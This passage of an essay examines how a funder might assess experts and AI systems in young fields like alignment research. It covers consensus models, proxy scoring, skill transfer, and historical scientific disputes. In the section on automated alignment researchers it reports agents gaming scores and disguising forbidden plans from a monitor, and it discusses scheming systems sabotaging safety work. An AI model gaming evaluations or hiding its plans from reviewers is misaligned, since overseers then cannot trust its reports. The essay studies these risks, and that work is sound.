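If the assumptions hold, this equals one judge's competence multiplied by the other's. Suppose judges A, B and C answer 200 questions. A and B match on 156, A and C on 140, and B and C on 135. The corrected agreements are 0.56, 0.40 and 0.35, so A's competence is

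√(0.56 × 0.40 ÷ 0.35) = 0.8

B's is then 0.56 ÷ 0.8 = 0.7, and C's is 0.40 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. Counting lucky guesses, the three should get 90, 85 and 75 percent of the answers right.

The model can also estimate the answers by giving more weight to competent judges. If A says yes to a question while B and C say no, A's answer gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of yes. B's and C's answers together give odds of about 17 to 1 in favour of no, so no is the better guess, with a probability of about 65 percent. Romney and colleagues calculate that nine judges with an average competence of 0.7 can settle about 95 percent of yes/no questions at 99 percent confidence.

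The method worked well on questions whose answers the researchers knew. They gave 41 students 40 true-or-false questions on general knowledge. The competences they estimated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with the students' actual scores. The model also recovered the correct answer to every question but one. It got that one wrong because most of the students thought that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton.

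That mistake shows a basic limit of the method. If A, B and C all reversed every answer, they would still agree on the same questions. The model would again give them competences of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, although they would now be right only 10, 15 and 25 percent of the time. Three astrologers who had learned astrology as well as A, B and C learned their subject could produce the same numbers. The model measures how well each judge knows the answers that the group shares.

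Judges who copy one another also break the second assumption and look more competent than they are. The third assumption is doubtful in alignment, where someone may be good at checking proofs and poor at interpreting experiments. The researchers' simulations suggest that the method works fairly well even when questions differ in difficulty, but the researchers advise against trusting its answer to any single question too much.

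### Pooling two schools

The model includes a check on whether the judges share an answer key. If they do, one set of positive competences should explain most of the pattern in their agreements, and any second pattern should be much weaker. In a Guatemalan town, 24 people classified 27 diseases as contagious or not. The main pattern accounted for 69 percent of the variation and the next for 8 percent, so they evidently shared a set of beliefs. When 23 people said which diseases needed hot or cold remedies, the first two patterns accounted for 23 and 20 percent, and many of the estimated competences were negative. Romney and colleagues concluded that these people did not share a set of beliefs about remedies.

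This check would help a funder who pooled judges from two schools of equal size that disagreed on half the questions. If every judge had a competence of 0.8 by their own school's answers, the corrected agreement would be 0.64 between judges from the same school and zero between judges from different schools. The check would then show two equally strong patterns of agreement, and the funder would know not to use the ratings.

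A small school in a large pool is harder to notice. Suppose the funder pools eight theorists with two experimentalists, each again with a competence of 0.8 by their own school's answers, and the schools disagree on only a quarter of the questions. Corrected agreement between the schools is then 0.32, and the best-fitting competences are about 0.80 for the theorists and 0.44 for the experimentalists. The main pattern is several times as strong as the next, so the data pass the check. The experimentalists look much less competent only because there are fewer of them, and the estimated answers match the theorists' wherever the schools disagree.

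The funder could avoid this by analysing each school separately. The results would show who knows each school's views best, which is useful for choosing a spokesperson, but they wouldn't show which school is right.

### Answers that are more popular than people expect

Methods based on agreement favour the majority, even when a minority knows something that the majority doesn't. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found a method that can select an informed minority's answer over the majority's. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because they knew it as a large, historic city. Those who correctly said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg.

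The researchers also asked everyone to predict how other people would answer. Those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. As a result, fewer people said yes than the group had predicted, and more said no. The method therefore selected no, because it picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people expect.

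To see why this can work, suppose 60 percent of people would answer "yes" if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90 percent would if it were. People know these percentages but not which situation they are in, so their predictions of the "yes" vote fall between the two, say at 75 percent on average. Philadelphia is not the capital, so the actual "yes" vote is 60 percent. That leaves 40 percent for "no", more than the 25 percent people predicted. The researchers proved that under their assumptions the correct answer always gets more votes than predicted, unless everyone chooses it.

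Asking people how confident they are doesn't solve the problem. The two camps on the Philadelphia question were about equally confident. The researchers also constructed two questions on which perfectly rational people would give the same votes with the same confidence, even though the correct answer was yes to one and no to the other.

They tested the method on 490 items, including state capitals, trivia, dermatologists' judgments of skin lesions and estimates of artwork prices. It made 21 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48 percent for state capitals but only 14 percent for trivia. On the 290 items for which people had stated their confidence, it made 24 percent fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote.

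The surprisingly popular method helps most when experts share a bias, as they did in pricing artworks. Art professionals know that expensive works are rare, so they tend to guess low. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 percent chance of putting it above $30,000, and a majority of the panel did so only 10 percent of the time. The method needed only about a quarter of the votes to call a work expensive, which removed the bias.

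An earlier method of Prelec's, the Bayesian truth serum, uses the same idea to score individuals. Part of each person's score is

log(actual share of votes for their answer ÷ predicted share)

In the example, people who said no would earn log(0.40 ÷ 0.25), or 0.47 using natural logarithms, while those who said yes would earn −0.22. The rest of the score rewards accurate predictions of how others will vote. In theory, answering honestly gives people their highest expected score if everyone else answers honestly too. A funder could average candidates' scores over many questions to see who tends to have information that others lack.

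### When people don't share a starting point

Both of Prelec's methods assume a common prior, meaning that before considering their private evidence, people agree on how probable each answer is and on how the votes would divide if it were correct. The assumption is plausible for questions about state capitals, but much less so for rival schools that disagree about what the evidence means.

Suppose 70 experimentalists and 30 theorists vote on whether a safety result from today's models will hold for far more capable ones. All the experimentalists vote "yes" and all the theorists vote "no". If the experimentalists rarely meet theorists, they may predict that 90 percent will vote "yes", while the theorists correctly predict 70 percent. The average prediction is then 84 percent, higher than the actual 70, so "no" is surprisingly popular and wins. If instead the experimentalists correctly predict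 70 percent and the theorists predict only 50, the average is 64 percent and "yes" wins. The evidence about future systems is the same in both cases, and the winner changes only because a different school misjudged the size of the other.

The survey by Berg and his co-authors found a mismatch like this. Most respondents did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years but thought their colleagues did, so "not within five years" was the surprisingly popular answer. Perhaps the respondents had good private reasons for doubt, or perhaps people who expected it soon wrote more online, which made their view seem more common than it was. The votes and predictions alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

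Prelec and colleagues present their method as suitable for questions whose answers nobody can verify, such as disputes about history or policy. Their proof covers such questions if its assumptions hold, but their experiments used only questions with known answers. They acknowledge that when the available evidence is misleading, the method may select the answer that best fits the evidence even though that answer is wrong.

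### Scoring against a respected group

A funder could instead compare candidates' forecasts with those of a group that has a good record. In proxy scoring, the group's forecast takes the place of the outcome in the Brier score:

(candidate's forecast − group's forecast)²

The funder gets the scores as soon as the forecasts are in. If the group's errors average out to zero and are unrelated to the candidates' forecasts, they add about the same amount to everyone's expected score and leave the ranking unchanged. If the group is usually off by 10 percentage points, for instance, that amount is about 0.01. Proxy scores can also depend less on luck, since a good forecast of 70 percent no longer looks poor just because the event didn't happen.

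Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, tested this on data from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament. They found that proxy scores were competitive with scores based on actual outcomes when there were few questions, which is when a funder most needs help. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an article by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters, it takes about 100 questions to distinguish accurate forecasters from lucky ones. The project needed nine months to build long enough records. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023), in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, note that past accuracy is still the best predictor of future accuracy, so proxy scores are mainly useful while a candidate's record is short.

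Proxy scoring fails if the group used as the proxy is biased. It would have failed, for example, if the funder had scored Christiano's and Yudkowsky's Olympiad forecasts against the superforecasters' 2.3 percent.

| Forecast | Proxy score | Brier score after the gold |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Christiano) | 0.003 | 0.846 |
| 16% (Yudkowsky) | 0.019 | 0.706 |
| Someone who said 50% | 0.228 | 0.250 |

Lower scores are better, so the proxy ranked the three in reverse order. This is only one question, but the superforecasters underestimated AI progress on others too. A bias across a whole subject doesn't average out when the funder adds more questions about that subject.

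### Predicting what others will say

Reciprocal scoring asks people to predict other forecasters' forecasts and rewards them for getting close. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that if teams must guess each other's answers and each expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural choice for all of them.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, randomly assigned forecasters to different scoring methods. On questions that later had clear answers, forecasters under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored on the outcomes, and both groups beat a control group. This is good evidence that the method motivates people to forecast carefully, but weaker evidence that the highest scorers know the most about the subject, which is what the funder wants to find out.

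*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes using reciprocal scoring for questions that are hard to score objectively, such as how likely a distant scenario is, which explanations offer real insight and which measures would reduce a risk the most. The funder could have candidates predict how a panel will rate ten alignment proposals. Reciprocal scoring has an advantage over proxy scoring here because candidates with unusual views don't have to hide them. They can state their own ratings separately and still score well for predicting the panel's.

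But a candidate can predict the panel's verdicts well just by knowing its members' opinions. Collins could probably have predicted many gravitational-wave physicists' verdicts without being able to do their work. A language model that has read thousands of posts by alignment researchers might do even better. If everyone expects the panel to favour experiments, candidates will predict that it does, whether or not experiments are the better investment. A panel with equal numbers from both schools would at least require candidates to understand both.

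The funder could use several of these methods together, since they fail for partly different reasons. None of them can expose a mistake that all the judges share.

| Method | What it can detect | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index | Judges who contradict their own ratings or can't distinguish between cases | A wrong theory, applied consistently; memory of earlier ratings |
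| Cultural consensus theory | Who knows a group's shared answers best, and sometimes that the group has none | A shared error; copying; a small school pooled with a large one |
| Surprisingly popular answers and the truth serum | A minority with information that the majority lacks | Schools that misjudge each other's size; evidence that misleads everyone |
| Proxy scoring | Forecasters who are close to a good group, before any outcomes arrive | A group that is biased about the subject |
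| Reciprocal scoring | Candidates who understand what a group thinks | Candidates who know the group's opinions but not the subject |

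## Carrying credibility over from fields that can be checked

Even if nobody can check a candidate's answers to the most important questions, the funder can ask how good the candidate is at something else. The theorist may have proved difficult theorems, and the AI system that offered to judge the proposals may solve very hard mathematics problems. It is natural to give such candidates some credit for their opinions on alignment too. This is different from trusting physicists because nuclear engineers rely on their results, since a working reactor tests the physics, while the only connection here between mathematics and alignment is that the same candidate is answering questions in both.

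### General ability and honest methods

The best argument for this inference is that success in different fields has common causes. One is general ability. Since Charles Spearman's work in 1904, psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Another is honest method. Someone who defines terms carefully, looks for counterexamples and admits mistakes in one field will probably do so in a second field too.

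There is some evidence that methods carry over. In 1988 Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett reported that graduate training in psychology and medicine improved students' statistical reasoning about everyday problems, but training in chemistry did not. The training may have helped because psychologists and doctors constantly deal with uncertain evidence about people. If so, experience with messy problems should count for more in conceptual alignment research than experience with neat ones.

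### Epistemic trespassing

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls it "epistemic trespassing" when experts pass judgment on questions in a field where they lack expertise. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later claimed that large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Trespassers may lack the second field's evidence or the skills to interpret it. They can reply that their skills transfer, but Ballantyne thinks they need evidence for this, and research on skill transfer is mostly discouraging.

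In a 1980 experiment, a student practised memorising strings of digits for about 230 hours. He went from remembering seven digits to nearly 80, but could still remember only about six letters. Expertise can be just as narrow in fields that require more thought. In 1983 James Voss and colleagues asked people how they would improve Soviet farming. Specialists on the Soviet Union began by working out what had caused the problem, while chemists tended to go straight to solutions, as undergraduates did.

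Trespassing, or making judgments outside one's own expertise, is less objectionable in a preparadigmatic field. Doctors had better evidence about vitamin C than Linus Pauling did, but nobody has shown that any school of AI alignment research has better judgment than a clever outsider. Still, members of a school know which ideas others have already tried and why they failed, and an outsider with a strong record in mathematics may not.

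### How much credit to give

The value of the inference depends on how closely skill in the two fields is correlated. Suppose that skill in each follows a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the average, so that about 2 percent of people are more than 2 above it. If a candidate's mathematical skill is x and the correlation is r, then

expected skill in the second field = r × x

and the candidate's actual skill varies around this with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). The table applies this to a candidate who is 3 standard deviations above average in mathematics.

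| Correlation | Expected skill in the second field | Chance of being more than 2 above average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 28% |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 75% |

At 0.8 the candidate is probably outstanding in the second field too. At 0.3 the candidate probably isn't, although their 12 percent chance is still about five times that of someone picked at random. A funder might reasonably put this candidate on a shortlist but shouldn't defer to them.

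A correlation between mathematical skill and skill in another field, measured in the general public, would also mislead a funder choosing among specialists. If the correlation is 0.8 in the general public, it falls to about 0.4 among people who are all at least 2 standard deviations above average in mathematics, because their mathematical skill varies much less. Mathematical skill may therefore help a funder reject weak applicants but be much less useful for ranking strong ones.

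Nobody can measure the correlation directly for conceptual alignment research, because there are no reliable scores for skill at it. Colleagues' ratings are a poor substitute. Theorists may rate mathematicians highly because they value mathematics, which would produce a high correlation whether or not mathematicians have better judgment about alignment.

A correlation found in people also may not hold for AI systems, since training on enormous numbers of problems with known answers might improve a model's mathematics and little else. Comparing many models doesn't solve this, because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so almost any two skills will look closely related. Shoe size and reading ability are similarly correlated among children of different ages, but shoe size doesn't help identify the better reader among children of the same age.

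### Strong mathematics and weaker research

In July 2025 the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Only months earlier, the original authors had rejected both papers that Claude Opus 4.8 agents wrote for Kirgis and colleagues. The contrast shows that rapid progress on questions with definite answers can coexist with poor judgment about which experiments to run, though it doesn't measure the gap within a single model, since the two results came from different ones.

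Researchers can study transfer more directly by training a model on one kind of task and testing it on another. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varies the training questions and compares two ways of rewarding a model's answers. A verifier checks whether an answer is correct, while a reward model estimates how good it is, based on preferences in its training data.

Models trained on ordinary chat requests with a reward model improved at mathematics almost as much as models trained on mathematics with a verifier. But training with a verifier improved open-ended answers only up to a point, whatever the training questions were. Further gains needed a reward model, and they grew as the training questions became more open-ended. The experiments used small models that answered without extended reasoning, and their open-ended tasks were very unlike alignment research. Still, they give the funder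 a reason to ask both how well a system does at mathematics and how developers trained it.

Gains on open-ended tasks are also hard to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that standard AI judges systematically underrated expert human writing relative to fluent text from models. If such a judge graded conceptual research before and after training, a more polished style could look like better thinking.

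Transfer between similar checkable tasks is easier to show. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), researchers trained a coding model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 programming tasks. Its scores on six outside benchmarks rose by between 4.7 and 20 percentage points. The 20-point gain was on a benchmark of multi-hour software projects, where the model completed five of 20 projects, up from one before the training. This is good evidence that training on some coding tasks improves performance on others, but it is little evidence about work that no hidden test can grade.

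### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In August 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a large test of whether AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 could find training methods that make other models behave better. The test covered alignment research whose results can be checked. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten well-known kinds of bad behaviour, each with several public benchmarks.

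For each one, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. An agent wrote a short paper describing its method before seeing any result, and an AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it. The score on each benchmark was the improvement from training divided by the gap between the original score and a perfect one. This is much like the measure called performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong generalisation.

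The researchers combined the benchmark scores using a geometric mean, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one of them. A method that closes 80 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 20 percent on another scores 40 percent overall, compared with 50 percent under an ordinary average. The table gives the best result Chen and colleagues report for each behaviour.

| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed |
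|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it privately knows is false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
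| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and almost always helped in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But the improvement did not carry over when agents worked on only one benchmark, so even between checkable tasks, transfer depended on having several different tests.

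The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each published on at least one of the ten behaviours. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the behaviours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Giving agents a human idea as a starting point did not improve their results.

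Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which favours them even if their ideas were no better. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high. The people may not have been the field's strongest researchers. The study is stronger evidence that agents can search cheaply (about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person) than that they have better research judgment.

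Much of this search stayed close to existing work. On sycophancy, for example, 98 percent of the methods followed an approach published in 2023. Following published work is a sensible way to raise a score, but it gives the funder little evidence about how the agents would handle a problem not yet defined in the literature.

The study also bears on whether honest methods carry over. Another monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents retested an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, but some tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the reported methods came from cheating. The researchers warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and an agent that cheats occasionally under close supervision might cheat more where nobody can check.

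The researchers considered this work comparatively safe to automate because it tests methods against an objective benchmark instead of relying on a fallible person's judgment. But language models graded some of the benchmarks, and a Claude model both ran and judged the simulated conversations. The check for lost abilities was also fairly loose. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by roughly 10 to 12 points in five of them. All ten still passed the check because the samples were too small to rule out chance.

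In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent for good behaviour in simulated conversations, close to the released model's 72. The test covered only the same ten behaviours, so it doesn't show that the two versions were about equally safe overall.

Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Their benchmarks are only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and they did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training. Agents also have no benchmark to improve on for dangerous behaviour that nobody has noticed yet. Other failures may appear only after days of work, which would make feedback much slower. The study raises an AI candidate's score in the checkable field, but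 the correlation in the table between that field and conceptual research remains unknown.

### Carlsmith's plan

Carlsmith's plan is to automate experimental work first, then use a great deal of it to find out when people can trust AI systems with conceptual research, rather than simply assuming that skill at experiments carries over. He is fairly optimistic about the first step because people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science.

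The automated researchers would improve two kinds of evaluation. One examines the research itself, perhaps by splitting it into smaller pieces that people and other AI systems can check. Experimenters could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, for example, and see whether AI assistance helps people find mistakes they had missed. The other examines how the research came about. Experimenters could study how a system's behaviour changes as tasks become harder to check, or look for signs of deception in its internal workings.

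An obvious objection is that this moves the gap without closing it. Planted mistakes have the same limits here as in a work test, and a pattern that holds for moderately difficult tasks may not hold for harder ones. Carlsmith accepts that such experiments are harder to run in philosophy or futurism, which have fewer settled answers to test against. People also have a weak record of evaluating conceptual research, and they disagree about whose work counts as top-level. If theorists and experimentalists each chose the examples of good research, they might approve different evaluation methods.

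More experiments may not help if they share a mistake. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that AI-generated results will have correlated errors because the agents share training data and model weights and their research relies on the same assumptions. Suppose each of three safety tests misses a dangerous model 10 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it only 0.1 percent of the time. If half of each test's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, they all miss it about 5 percent of the time, or fifty times as often. People who overlooked the blind spot could badly overestimate a system's safety even if they reported every test accurately.

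Omissions are another problem. A researcher can often check an AI system's claim that an argument has overlooked something, but may have no way to check its claim that nothing is missing. Rewarding systems for useful criticisms helps more with claims that something is missing than with claims that nothing is.

A system secretly working against its users could also sabotage the plan. Carlsmith suggests using systems without long-term goals, detecting and preventing such scheming, or, as a dangerous last resort, taking only work that people can check very thoroughly. He is more hopeful about getting safe experimental work from such a system than safe conceptual work. He also worries that developers won't have enough time or put in enough effort.

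Whether the plan works depends largely on how early researchers need conceptual breakthroughs. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI systems that match top alignment researchers without relying on major ideas that experiments can't test. If the theorist is right that researchers must first understand what a goal is, the plan could stall at the start. It is still worth trying, because even a failure could show where evaluation stops working.

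### Starting from an earlier state of a field

Besides tests on unpublished research, Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggests testing AI systems in a field that people now understand well enough to judge. Developers would hide the later discoveries from the system, then see how much progress it makes on its own, starting from before the field had a shared paradigm. They could filter those discoveries out of the training data, train a new system only on material from before an early date, or transfer another system's abilities to a new one without the relevant knowledge.

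For example, a system might receive only what people studying electricity had written by 1745, including reports of the newly invented Leyden jar. Researchers could ask it which experiments to do next and which theory to develop. They would look for signs of judgment, such as whether it dropped ideas that failed and recognised the jar's importance before being told of that importance. It would not need to reproduce Franklin's theory exactly, since it might find another good approach.

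This tests the skill the funder cares about more closely than a mathematics exam does, because the system has to work without agreed methods while the judges know how things turned out. Greenblatt thinks such analogies would allow the most thorough testing, and suggests string theory as a field where people have enough experience to judge. A test could also cover the equivalent of several years' research, which would take an AI system about a month if it worked 50 times as fast as a person.

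*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025) proposes a similar test within alignment. Developers would withhold research published from 2020 to 2025 from an AI system and see how much of it the system could discover. This test doesn't need an analogy with another field, but people would again disagree about which discoveries mattered. Rediscovering emergent misalignment would impress experimentalists, but theorists might not think it important.

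Hiding the answers is difficult in either case. Later writing is full of hints, and even ordinary modern words like "battery" reveal something about electricity. A commenter on *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* pointed out that developers would have to severely restrict a system's knowledge to stop it from distinguishing a test from original research. The funder might then be testing a much less capable system than the one on offer.

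The test can only use fields where at least some questions were eventually settled. Early electrical research qualifies because later experiments settled many of its questions. Such fields may be unusually easy cases, and conceptual alignment research may turn out to be more like a field where nothing was ever settled.

There are also few suitable fields. If a system succeeded in three out of four, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 19 to 99 percent. Greenblatt acknowledges that the tests would take a lot of work to set up. He also thinks a system's alignment matters less for success in these fields than for making good strategic decisions, and he again sets scheming aside.

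Failure would be easier to interpret than success, provided the restricted system was still capable in other ways. If a system with excellent mathematics scores repeatedly failed to abandon bad theories in fields where the answers are now known, the funder should give those scores little weight as evidence of judgment about alignment. Success would justify more trust, especially if the researchers had chosen a varied set of fields in advance.

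## How disputed experts fared in young sciences

The funder can also test the cues that novices rely on by looking at past disputes whose outcomes are now known and asking which cues would have led a novice to the right people at the time. Historians have studied the five disputes below in detail. Three of the disputed claims turned out to be right, at least on their main point, and two were wrong.

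### Semmelweis and childbed fever

Between 1840 and 1846, childbed fever killed more than 7 percent of the mothers in the first maternity clinic of the Vienna General Hospital, where doctors and students worked. Far fewer died in the second clinic, which trained midwives. Ignaz Semmelweis, an assistant physician in the first clinic, concluded that doctors were carrying decaying matter from the morgue on their hands. In May 1847 he made the staff disinfect their hands with a chlorine solution, and mortality fell to 1.27 percent in 1848.

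Semmelweis had eminent supporters, including Ferdinand von Hebra and Joseph Skoda, although in the popular version proud doctors ignored a lone genius who had proved his case. *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected* (Kadar and Croft, 2020) shows that his evidence first reached readers in a misleading form. In announcing the results, Hebra claimed that mortality had fallen from 18 to 2.45 percent. The 18 percent figure came from just two bad months, April and May 1847, and mortality had been below 4 percent in each of the three months before.

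Friedrich Wieger, an obstetrician who had visited the clinic, published better figures in 1849. They showed that 45 women had died in 1848, less than a fifth of the lowest total for any year before the disinfection began. A Paris medical journal still objected that childbed fever came and went in epidemics, so something else could have caused the fall. Semmelweis's chief, Johann Klein, made the same objection.

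The objection was reasonable, because mortality had risen from 1 percent in February 1847 to 17 percent in April and May before anyone disinfected their hands. But a sceptic could have checked it by comparing the first clinic with the midwives' clinic. If the epidemic had faded by itself, deaths should have fallen in both clinics, whereas disinfection should have closed the gap between them. The authorities had also once swapped the two clinics' wards, and mortality had stayed higher in the first clinic, so the rooms were probably not the cause.

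Historians still disagree about why doctors resisted Semmelweis's theory. Uppsala University's *Why did doctors refuse to wash their hands?* (2025) describes a study that attributes their resistance to the theory's poor fit with accepted ideas, not to weak evidence. Both explanations could be partly right, since doctors who knew nothing of germs had more reason to suspect a coincidence. *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)* suggests that doctors also resisted the theory because it made them responsible for their patients' deaths. *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis* (2022) argues that he was not the excellent reasoner philosophers have taken him for, but Kadar and Croft think it gets the history of his theory wrong.

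Semmelweis died in 1865. According to *Rediscovering Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818-1865)*, his work gained acceptance about fifteen years later, when doctors adopted the germ theory of disease. Legends then grew up around him. For example, Lerner notes in *Searching for Semmelweis* that the surgeon Joseph Lister never paid him the famous tribute that people still quote.

### Wegener and continental drift

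Alfred Wegener was a respected German meteorologist, but not a geologist, when he proposed in 1912 that continents move. His theory explained why distant continents have similar fossils and some places once had very different climates. Many American geologists were hostile to it. William Scott of Princeton called it "utter damned rot" in 1923, according to The Mountain Mystery's *100 Years of Drift* (2016).

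Geologists seriously debated several mechanisms that might have moved the continents, according to the historian Oreskes in *Continental Drift*. She therefore calls it false to say, as Inside Science and most accounts do, that Wegener's theory was rejected because he could not explain what moved them. Reginald Daly of Harvard thought that continents might slide downhill over a glassy layer. The British geologist Arthur Holmes suggested that heat from radioactivity drove slow currents beneath the continents that carried them along, which is close to the modern explanation.

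Oreskes gives three other reasons for the American reaction. American geologists thought good scientists should weigh several hypotheses, but Wegener seemed to have started with one and looked for support. They also interpreted the past by what they could observe in the present, which is harder to do if the continents were once somewhere else. Finally, drift conflicted with a model of how the earth's crust floats on denser material. This model had predicted gravity measurements across the United States very precisely.

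The gravity model shows how a link to a checkable field can mislead. Its success was good evidence that the crust floats, which helped Wegener's case, since a floating continent might move. But American geologists also thought it confirmed the version of the model that ruled out drift. In 1933 two of them explained the similar fossils by narrow land bridges that had since sunk. The fossils were the only evidence for these bridges, but the idea won wide acceptance.

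Historians have often blamed a 1926 symposium of petroleum geologists for turning Americans against Wegener. *American Intransigence* (2007) disputes this, and also argues that the symposium's case was too weak to justify rejecting every form of continental drift.

In the 1950s, measurements of magnetism in rocks revived Wegener's theory that continents move. Geophysicists then predicted that if new sea floor spreads outwards while the earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, the sea floor should have parallel stripes of opposite magnetism. Researchers had confirmed this by 1966, partly with data from studies the US Navy funded for military purposes. Wegener had died in 1930. One of his most influential critics, the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, lived until 1989 and never accepted the theory.

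### Phrenology

Franz Gall, a Viennese physician, taught that the brain consists of many organs, each responsible for one ability or trait. He also taught that the skull follows the brain's shape so closely that an examiner can measure these organs from outside. This theory, phrenology, now seems absurd, but a novice in the 1830s would have found in it most of the signs of a serious science.

Kaufman and Blomfield (2002) report in *The Museums of the Edinburgh Phrenological Society* that the Edinburgh society eventually had more than 600 members, about 100 of them from the medical profession. It published a journal from 1824 to 1847 and collected more than 2,500 items, including skulls and casts of heads. Within fifteen years of the society's founding in 1820, Britain had more than forty other phrenological societies. A book by George Combe, one of the Edinburgh society's founders, had sold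 about 350,000 copies by 1900, according to the University of Edinburgh's *The Rise of Phrenology in Edinburgh*.

Combe, a lawyer and a novice in the subject, attended public debates in 1816 between Gall's disciple Johann Spurzheim and John Gordon, a distinguished anatomist. He wrongly sided with Spurzheim and became a phrenologist. Gordon's profession was a better guide to who was right than the debates were, because an anatomist could check whether the outside of a skull matches the brain without knowing anything about personality.

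The movement's funding was another warning sign. William Ramsay Henderson, a member of the society who died in 1832, left a fortune to promote phrenology, and all the early trustees were members too. Combe was one of them, and the trust spent much of its money on cheap editions of his books. It also supported the journal and often paid lecturers' expenses, so some of the enthusiasm that a novice saw was advertising.

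No single experiment ended phrenology. Evangelical members left the Edinburgh society when it banned discussion of theology, as the University of Edinburgh's *The Fall of Phrenology in Edinburgh* explains. In London, phrenologists split in 1842 over whether their science proved that the mind is purely material. The Victorian Web dates the end of most phrenological societies to the 1850s. Though the theory failed, Gall's idea that different parts of the brain do different things was correct and useful.

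### Weber and the experimenters' regress

Joseph Weber built the first working detectors for gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. His detectors were large aluminium bars. Around 1970 he reported signals that implied about 1,000 times more waves than physicists expected from the theory. Six other experiments found nothing. Other physicists didn't read the paper Weber published in 1996.

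If each of these six experiments had an independent 50 percent chance of missing waves as strong as Weber's, all six would miss them only 1.6 percent of the time. But a defender of Weber could say that the critics' detectors didn't work and would have missed the waves every time. If so, the six failures would be no evidence against him.

Collins calls this problem the experimenters' regress. Physicists normally judge a detector by whether it finds what is there, but here they disagreed about whether there was anything to find. Collins (2018) explains in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* that an experiment also depends on tacit knowledge, so outsiders can't tell from a description whether someone did it properly. In Collins's view, Weber lost both because of the negative results and because certain scientists worked hard to get everyone to agree on which experiments were competent.

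The regress does not affect every device. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* cites one of Collins's own examples, a scientist who struggled to build a new kind of laser. Once the laser could vaporise concrete, everyone agreed that it worked.

Allan Franklin, a historian and philosopher of physics, thinks that physicists escaped the regress in Weber's case too. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, summarises Franklin as replying that calibration can validate results independently of how anyone interprets them. Weber's critics sent pulses of known energy into their detectors and could detect them, but neither they nor Weber could detect the pulses using Weber's method of analysis.

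Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* lists further evidence against Weber. The critics exchanged data and computer programs, and still found no waves when they analysed their own data by his method. Weber admitted that a programming error had created false matches between his two detectors. He had also reported matches between two sets of data that were actually recorded four hours apart.

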